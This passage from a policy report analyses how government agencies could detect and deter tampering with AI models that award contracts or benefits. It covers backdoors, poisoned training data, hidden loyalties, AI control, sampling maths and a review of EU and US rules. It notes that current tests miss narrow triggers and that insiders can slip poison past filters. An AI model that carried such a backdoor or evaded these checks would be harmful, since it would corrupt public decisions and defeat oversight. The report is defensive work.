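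FAI proposes that Congress set up its own evaluator, either in the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, or in a new body equally independent of the president. The evaluator would have legal authority to test both the models that agencies use and the commercial versions that most government offices rely on. It would report to Congress and publish its results where possible. Until the evaluator exists, FAI wants nonprofits and independent researchers to test the commercial models, which congressional staff also use.

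### Objections to a congressional evaluator

Congress has political interests too. When the president's party controls it, its leaders may not want to find that a model favours the president, and when the opposition does, they may be too eager to find it. AI companies want favourable laws from Congress, so they also have reasons to please its evaluator. This is a good argument against making Congress the only judge, but a weaker one against adding it as a second judge, because someone who wanted to hide a loyalty would then have to get past two sets of testers with different superiors.

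The evaluator might also give false reassurance. FAI suggests that regular testing would benefit companies because they could truthfully tell an official who wanted a backdoor that they couldn't insert one without detection. Current tests can't support that claim because they often miss narrow loyalties and triggers based on meaning. Unless the evaluator could examine the weights and training data, a clean report would be weak evidence against the most serious forms of tampering.

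Giving it that access would create new risks. More people could copy the weights or study a model's weaknesses, and some of them might be bribed. The executive would probably resist most strongly giving access to classified military systems, where a hidden loyalty could do the most harm.

It is also hard to decide what counts as disloyal. FAI wants models to be loyal to the law and the Constitution above any official, but people disagree about what the law requires, and two federal courts reached opposite conclusions about Anthropic's designations as a supply-chain risk. The evaluator could more easily defend a test for unequal treatment, such as giving a model the same evidence of wrongdoing against officials of different parties. Even then, FAI's proposal would let the evaluator test and report but not stop an agency from using a model. FedRAMP had the power to refuse GCC High, but it yielded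 and approved it.

### What audit offices have examined so far

Around 2020, GAO found that agencies' own security reviews of cloud services were sometimes poor. A former reviewer told ProPublica that FedRAMP then began to examine new applications more closely. So a report to Congress can change how officials work, although this one didn't prevent the later decision on GCC High.

Brazil's federal audit court has audited the software that settles benefit claims at INSS. The resulting order dealt with errors that harm claimants, and nothing reported about the audit suggests that the court looked for tampering.

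The institute's internal auditors also concentrated on harm to claimants when they examined 261 automatic refusals. Checking refusals is a sensible way to find people the software has treated unfairly, but it would miss a fraud ring that sells approvals. The software granted about 263,000 claims in the same six months. If one approval in a thousand were corrupt, a random sample of 261 approvals would have only a 23% chance of including any corrupt ones. A sample of about 3,000 would have a 95% chance, but the auditors would still have to recognise them as corrupt.

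## Which safeguards should grow with a model's authority?

If INSS's auditors checked a few thousand approvals instead of a few hundred refusals, they would be much more likely to find a fraud ring. But detection is only one term in the payoff model. An agency can also reduce what an attacker stands to gain, make the attack more expensive, increase the penalty, or keep the power to reverse a corrupt decision.

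| Term in the payoff model | Safeguards that change it |
|---|---|
| Gain, $G$ | Caps on the value and number of decisions, several different models |
| Cost, $C$ | Records of where data came from, signed model versions, changes that need two people |
| Detection, $q$ | Random re-decision, logs that nobody can edit, protection for whistleblowers |
| Penalty, $F$ | Criminal and civil liability |
| Share of the gain that the agency can undo, $u$ | Delay, appeal |

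In the tender example, the break-even detection rate is 16% when the ministry follows the model one time in ten, and 68% when it follows the model nine times in ten. A ministry that gives the model more authority therefore needs safeguards that raise the detection rate to match.

### Limiting the gain

Capping the value of the contracts a model can award reduces the incentive to tamper with it, even if nobody ever discovers the tampering. Suppose 20 of the ministry's 200 contracts account for 60% of what the corrupt bidder could win. If a human panel awards those 20 and the model handles the other 180, the bidder's expected gain from corrupting the model falls from €4.5 million to €1.8 million at an authority of 0.9, and the break-even rate falls from 68% to 45%.

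Corrupt officials could split a large contract into small ones to stay under the cap, so the ministry should also limit how much any one company wins through the model. If a panel takes over after a company's twentieth win, a successful attack brings in at most €1 million. The expected gain is then €500,000, and the break-even rate returns to 16%. The limit works only if the ministry knows who owns each bidder, because a cheat could otherwise spread the wins over several companies.

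A ministry can also limit how long tampering lasts. If it awards the 200 contracts over a year and reinstalls the approved model, prompt and thresholds every month, an unauthorised edit affects about 17 contracts before it is erased. But an insider could make the edit again, and reinstalling doesn't remove a backdoor in the approved version.

Banerjee and Aarne describe a broader approach called AI control. The operator assumes that someone may have compromised the model, and so gives it narrow tasks, isolates it from other systems and monitors what it does. An attacker has fewer ways to profit from a tender model that can read bids and write scores but can't send emails or edit the contract register.

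The ministry could also divide the work among models from different developers. Suppose it draws lots to decide which of three models scores each tender, and investigators have a 30% chance of exposing an attack on any one of them. With a single model, the bidder's expected profit at an authority of 0.9 is about €2.5 million. With three, corrupting one model brings in a third as much, and the expected profit is €350,000. Corrupting all three costs three times as much and gives investigators three chances, so the bidder would lose about €70,000 on average.

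Banerjee and Aarne suggest that the US government buy models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and have employees use each model to check the others' work. If all three scored every tender and the majority decided, one corrupted model could swing the result only when the other two disagreed. If they disagreed on 20% of tenders, the expected gain would be €900,000 and the break-even rate 28%. Both calculations assume that the models fail independently, but models from different companies may have learned from the same poisoned web pages, and a single administrator may control the prompts of all three.

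### Buterin's market of competing models

Vitalik Buterin's alternative to a single AI that hands out money is an open market in which developers enter competing models and a human jury evaluates them, ForkLog reported. Buterin, who first proposed this approach in 2024 and calls it "info finance", argued that it gives both developers and outside observers a reason to find and fix problems quickly.

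A jury that decided every case would make the models pointless, so it would have to rely on spot checks. If the models' owners can't predict which cases the jury will pick, they have a reason to do well on all of them. They may also look for hidden favouritism in a rival's model if exposing it wins them business. That scrutiny could help with benefit fraud, which no rival normally has a reason to report.

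Random spot checks would usually miss a backdoor that affects a single application. A jury that checks 25 of 500 grant applications has a 5% chance of picking the one that the attacker rigged. Letting unsuccessful applicants and rival owners nominate cases for review would improve the odds of catching it. An open market would also let attackers enter a model of their own instead of corrupting someone else's.

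Sreeram Kannan raised an objection that is harder to answer, arguing that markets are weak at deciding what to fund because there is often no objectively right answer, even in hindsight. The jury would then reward models for matching its tastes, and anyone who influenced the jurors would influence every model that learned to match those tastes. The proposal therefore seems better suited to claims that can be checked than to grants, although Buterin proposed it for funding decisions.

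### Making the attack more expensive

Data provenance is a record of where training data came from and what happened to it afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record the address and date of each web source, the model that wrote each synthetic example, and every filter they applied. Developers would keep the data in write-once storage, which nobody can edit later. They could also plant known poisoned examples to see whether the filters catch them, since a failure might mean someone had weakened the filters.

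Better filters mainly hinder outsiders. If the filters catch 99.9% of poisoned text instead of 99%, an outsider has to plant ten times as much to get the same amount through, but an insider who knows how to get past them may not have to plant any more than before.

Signed model versions protect the later stages. The developer computes a hash of the approved file and signs the hash with a secret key, and the agency uses a matching public key to confirm that the file arrived unchanged. The developer's signature covers only that file, so the agency should then sign its own complete setup, including the system prompt, score thresholds and connected software. A signature shows who approved a version, but the approver may have been dishonest.

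Requiring two people for every change helps mainly by making the attack likely to fail. The administrator in the tender example could rig the model with €5,000 worth of effort and a 95% chance of success. If a colleague charges €500,000 to approve the change, the break-even rate at an authority of 0.9 falls only from 81% to 76%. But if just one colleague in 20 would agree to help, and the administrator can't choose who reviews the change, the chance of success drops to just under 5% and the break-even rate to 17%. An honest colleague may also report the attempt.

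Nobody knows how much it would cost to corrupt a leading model. Banerjee and Aarne propose that teams from US intelligence agencies test developers' systems by attacking them, and that private security companies try to poison frontier models. These exercises would expose weaknesses and give governments a first estimate of that cost, $C$.

### How many decisions should an agency check?

In random re-decision, officials draw some of the model's cases at random and decide them again from the original documents, without seeing the model's answer. If an attacker has altered a share $p$ of all decisions, a sample of $n$ has a chance of $1-(1-p)^n$ of including at least one. For a 95% chance, the agency needs

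$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The sample needs about 300 cases if the attacker altered 1% of decisions and about 3,000 if the attacker altered 0.1%. Its size hardly depends on how many decisions the model makes, as long as there are many more of them than the sample, so very large programmes need to check the smallest share of their decisions.

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every altered decision. If they recognise only a share $r$, the agency needs about $3/(pr)$ cases. In one experiment described earlier, people who saw a model's wrong suggestions rejected 39% of them. At that rate the agency would need about 770 cases instead of 300, which is a good reason to hide the model's answer from reviewers. For close tenders, a single disagreement between the model and a blind reviewer is weak evidence of tampering, because honest evaluators also disagree.

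Small programmes have to check a far larger share of their decisions. If the bidder rigged two of the ministry's 200 tenders, officials would have to redo 155 tenders to have a 95% chance of including at least one rigged one.

The sample should also include cases where the model recommended doing nothing, such as companies it did not flag for investigation. As in an election audit, officials should lock the records first and then draw cases in a way no insider can predict.

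### Why large decisions need more checks

Financial auditors often use monetary-unit sampling, which gives every euro, rather than every transaction, the same chance of selection. Suppose an agency awards 1,000 grants of €10,000 and 20 grants of €500,000, €20 million in all. It could draw 60 grants at random, or it could line up all the euros, pick a random starting point, select every 333,333rd euro, and examine the grants those euros belong to. The second method selects 60 euros but only 50 grants, because some large grants contain two of the selected euros.

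| Method | Chance of drawing one rigged grant of €500,000 | Chance of drawing at least one of 50 rigged grants of €10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Every grant equally likely | 6% | 96% |
| Every euro equally likely | 100% | 79% |

Both attackers steal €500,000. Weighting by value makes many small thefts slightly easier to get away with, but an attacker who knows the method will choose whichever kind of theft is less likely to be sampled. The chance of sampling the attacker's choice is 6% under the first method and 79% under the second.

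The payoff model also gives a target for each decision. If rigging one decision costs almost nothing and is sure to work, the attacker breaks even when $(1-q)v = qF$, so the agency needs a detection rate of at least

$$q = \frac{v}{v+F}$$

With a penalty equivalent to €2 million, the target detection rate is 2.4% for a decision worth €50,000 to the attacker, 20% for one worth €500,000 and 71% for one worth €5 million. If reviewers recognise half of the corrupt decisions they re-examine, they would have to re-examine about 5% of the first group and 40% of the second. For the third group, even re-examining every decision would not be enough. An agency should keep decisions that large away from the model, or find another way to reduce what an attacker could gain from them.

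Agencies should weight cases by what a corrupt person would pay for the result, which can be very different from the amount in the agency's accounts. A building permit might bring a city a €500 fee and the developer €5 million, and a decision not to investigate someone doesn't appear in any budget.

### Logs, whistleblowers and liability

Logs help investigators notice tampering and identify who did it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording who approved each new version of a model, what tests it went through and how it should behave. As with the other evidence, a different office should hold these logs.

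Protecting whistleblowers can make up for some of the staff that automation removes. In the earlier example, three employees who each had a 5% chance of spotting and reporting fraud gave a 14% chance that at least one would do so. If safe ways to report and protection from dismissal raised each person's chance to 20%, the combined chance would be 49%, about the same as with 13 employees at the original rate.

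Liability raises $F$ for attackers whom a court can reach. Under the US False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly submits false claims for payment can owe three times what the government lost, and a whistleblower who brings the case can keep a share of the money recovered. The Act might apply to a supplier that planted a backdoor and sold the model as clean, but this would probably be a new question for the courts.

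Holding a careless supplier liable gives it a reason to spend more on prevention and testing, which raises $C$ and $q$, though it doesn't punish the outsider who slipped poison past the supplier. Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, calls for enforceable accountability for agencies and their vendors, but Sill's examples are mistakes rather than tampering, such as software that wrongly flags a benefit application as suspicious. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that the liability of AI developers and the organisations that use their systems is hard to assess without concrete rules.

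Heavy liability can also give a supplier a reason to keep quiet about a backdoor it has found, if admitting it would mean owing millions. A law could therefore reduce the damages for companies that report tampering promptly.

### Keeping decisions reversible

The original payoff model assumed that an agency that catches the attacker can undo the whole gain. If it can undo only a share $u$, the break-even rate becomes

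$$q^* = \frac{G-C}{uG+F}$$

Reversibility matters much more for a model with high authority. At an authority of 0.1, reducing $u$ from 1 to 0.5 raises the break-even rate only from 16% to 18%. At 0.9, it raises the rate from 68% to 104%, so the attack would be profitable even if detection were certain. To have any chance of deterring the bidder at that level, the ministry must be able to undo at least 53% of the gain.

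EU procurement law already requires a pause of at least ten days between announcing the winner of a larger contract and signing it, so that losing bidders can object. A ministry could use this pause to re-evaluate a sample of the awards. Appeals also make decisions reversible, but only for people who know that a decision harmed them.

### What existing rules require

Existing rules for AI use several different triggers, and only some of these depend on how much authority a model has.

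The "high-risk" class in the EU's AI Act includes stand-alone AI systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to The National Law Review. The class also covers decisions about eligibility for essential public benefits, but not public procurement, so a model that awards road contracts could escape duties that apply to one screening applicants for a clerical job. The Act aims to protect people's health, safety and rights, and a rigged tender may not obviously harm anyone's rights.

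A system in one of the listed areas can avoid the high-risk label if it only does a limited job, such as a narrow or preparatory task, and doesn't materially influence the decision. This exemption comes close to a test of effective authority. Article 15 of the Act also requires high-risk systems to withstand unauthorised third parties who try to alter their output, and it mentions poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components. It is less clear how this applies when an authorised employee tampers with a system or a supplier corrupts its own model.

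These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July and postponed them, according to the law firm Cooley. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, says the rules for stand-alone systems will now apply from 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, which represents the European leasing industry.

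*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), a memo, sets the US rules on high-impact AI, which can apply even when a person signs the decision. Agencies must test a high-impact system before deploying it, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators, and offer human review and appeal where appropriate. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and another official must sign to accept the risk.

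Most of these requirements concern errors, discrimination and privacy. Agencies must also monitor security and watch for changes after deployment, which could reveal some tampering. But an agency that can't see inside a model may test it only by asking questions and reading the answers, and such tests rarely find a secret loyalty. The memo also sets no rate for re-deciding cases. It excludes national security systems, and its definition of AI leaves out software that follows only rules written by people, as Eddie Tipton's lottery program did.

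An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The systems an agency depends on most could therefore be the easiest to exempt, and they may also be the most valuable to corrupt. Limited pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the requirements or stop using the AI. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some had complied, others had reclassified uses or still had work to finish, and a few seemed to have missed the deadline. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reported in August that the government's personnel agency thinks AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category. That may be right for some tools, but reclassifying a model removes safeguards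 without reducing its effective authority.

US purchasing rules proposed by the General Services Administration in June 2026 have a different trigger. The draft clause would apply to contracts in which a language model processes government data. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, explain that its duties would extend to developers, operators and other companies in the supply chain, even those with no direct government contract. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, reports that AI-specific purchasing rules, including some changes requested by industry groups, were due to take effect on 19 October. Covering upstream suppliers could help protect against supply-chain compromise. However, the June draft is about safeguarding data, and it would treat a model that sorts letters the same as one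 that awards contracts if both handled government data.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, from the US research organisation RAND, sets five security levels for AI developers, based on how capable an attacker they want to stop, from amateurs to the most capable states. The report is about theft, and Banerjee and Aarne say that no equivalent framework exists for protecting models from tampering. They want NIST to write voluntary frameworks for this. Restricting access to the weights helps against both threats, but a saboteur may only need to insert 50 short training examples, which is far less data than the enormous file a thief has to get out.

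The newest commitments come from a voluntary accord that the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with President Trump in September 2026. The leaders promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditors' reports, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). In December they agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

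The accord is mainly a response to models that misbehave on their own. Its controls should ensure that models don't access computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor could also look for secret loyalties, but the published descriptions of the commitments don't mention them. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who audits the auditors. Desai isn't neutral, because he runs a company that sells AI assessments, but the false pollution reports in Gujarat show why the question matters when companies hire their own auditors.

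| Rule or commitment | Trigger for stricter safeguards | Deliberate tampering | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk class | Area of use and influence on the decision | Covered, at least when outsiders do it | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US high-impact rules | The output is a principal basis for a serious decision | Partly covered through security monitoring | Deadline passed in April 2026 |
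| US purchasing clause, June draft | A language model processes government data | Mainly about protecting data | Purchasing rules due to start in October 2026 |
| RAND's security levels | Capability of the attacker | Mainly about theft | Voluntary |
| White House accord | The company signed it | Not mentioned in published descriptions | Voluntary, first deadlines on 31 December 2026 |

### Minimum safeguards for each step

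None of these rules matches a full set of safeguards to each level of authority. The table below is based on the evidence and calculations so far and is not an official standard. Each step keeps the earlier safeguards and adds new ones.

| What the model does | Minimum safeguards to add |
|---|---|
| Informs officials | Keep the original documents, scan incoming files for hidden text, sign the approved model and prompt, and log every change |
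| Drafts decisions | Require two people for changes, obtain provenance records for fine-tuning data, and compare some drafts with another developer's model |
| Recommends, and a person signs | Plant wrong recommendations in close cases to test reviewers, re-decide a sample weighted by value, and test for favouritism towards likely beneficiaries |
| Decides, and the citizen can contest it | Cap the value of each decision and each beneficiary's total, give independent testers access to the weights, delay large payments, and prepare to reopen every case that a faulty version decided |
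| Decides, and nobody can reverse it | Do not delegate the decision unless an independent person or system can stop each action before it takes effect |

An agency should choose the row by the model's effective authority. If reviewers accept most of the wrong recommendations in a test, the model is making the decisions in practice, and the agency should apply the safeguards for the next step. A model shared by many offices may need stronger safeguards than its role in any one office would require, because an attacker could profit from all the offices at once.

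Combining safeguards can offset a large increase in authority. If the ministry keeps the 20 most valuable contracts for a human panel and divides the rest at random among three independent models, corrupting one of the models brings an expected gain of €600,000. The break-even rate is then 19%, close to the 16% for a single model that the ministry rarely follows.

### Would the safeguards cost more than delegation saves?

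In a large programme, the checks can take little staff time. If re-deciding a benefit claim takes 14 minutes, a sample of 3,000 takes 700 hours, which is less than one full-time employee's work over six months. INSS would need about 150 employees to review every automatic decision.

The objection is much stronger for the 200 tenders, where officials would have to redo 155 to reliably find two rigged awards. A ministry in that position might do better to leave the decisions to people and use the model to summarise bids or check arithmetic. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of the technical safeguards they propose would slow developers down, and that storing a full record of every training step would probably take too much space. Agencies that use the same model can at least share the cost of testing it.

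### Does every check add another insider?

Each tester, auditor and log-keeper is someone an attacker could bribe. Adding these people can make tampering easier or harder, depending on what they can do. Requiring a second person to approve each change makes an attack harder, as in elections. But if ten people can each change the model alone, and each has an independent 1% chance of being willing to help an attacker, the chance that at least one would help is nearly 10%.

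Checkers should therefore be able to read the records and stop a decision, but not to change the model or choose a different winner. A corrupt checker could still abuse the power to stop decisions, for example by blocking a rival's contract until the rival gives up. To prevent this, the agency can set a time limit on each block, after which someone else must review it.

### What if slow human decisions do more harm?

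If a model decides faster and makes fewer mistakes than officials do, an agency that refuses to use it because someone might tamper with it may leave people worse off. People who wait months for a benefit may go into debt, and officials can take bribes or overlook defects, as the Los Angeles court staff did.

But among these safeguards, only delays, caps and human panels hold up decisions. Signatures, logs and two-person changes add no time to a claim, and officials can re-decide a sample after the agency has paid. Agencies can therefore reserve the slower safeguards for cases where a mistake would be expensive and hard to reverse. For instance, a benefits agency could pay a routine maternity claim immediately but wait a week before sending an unusually large back payment to a newly changed bank account.
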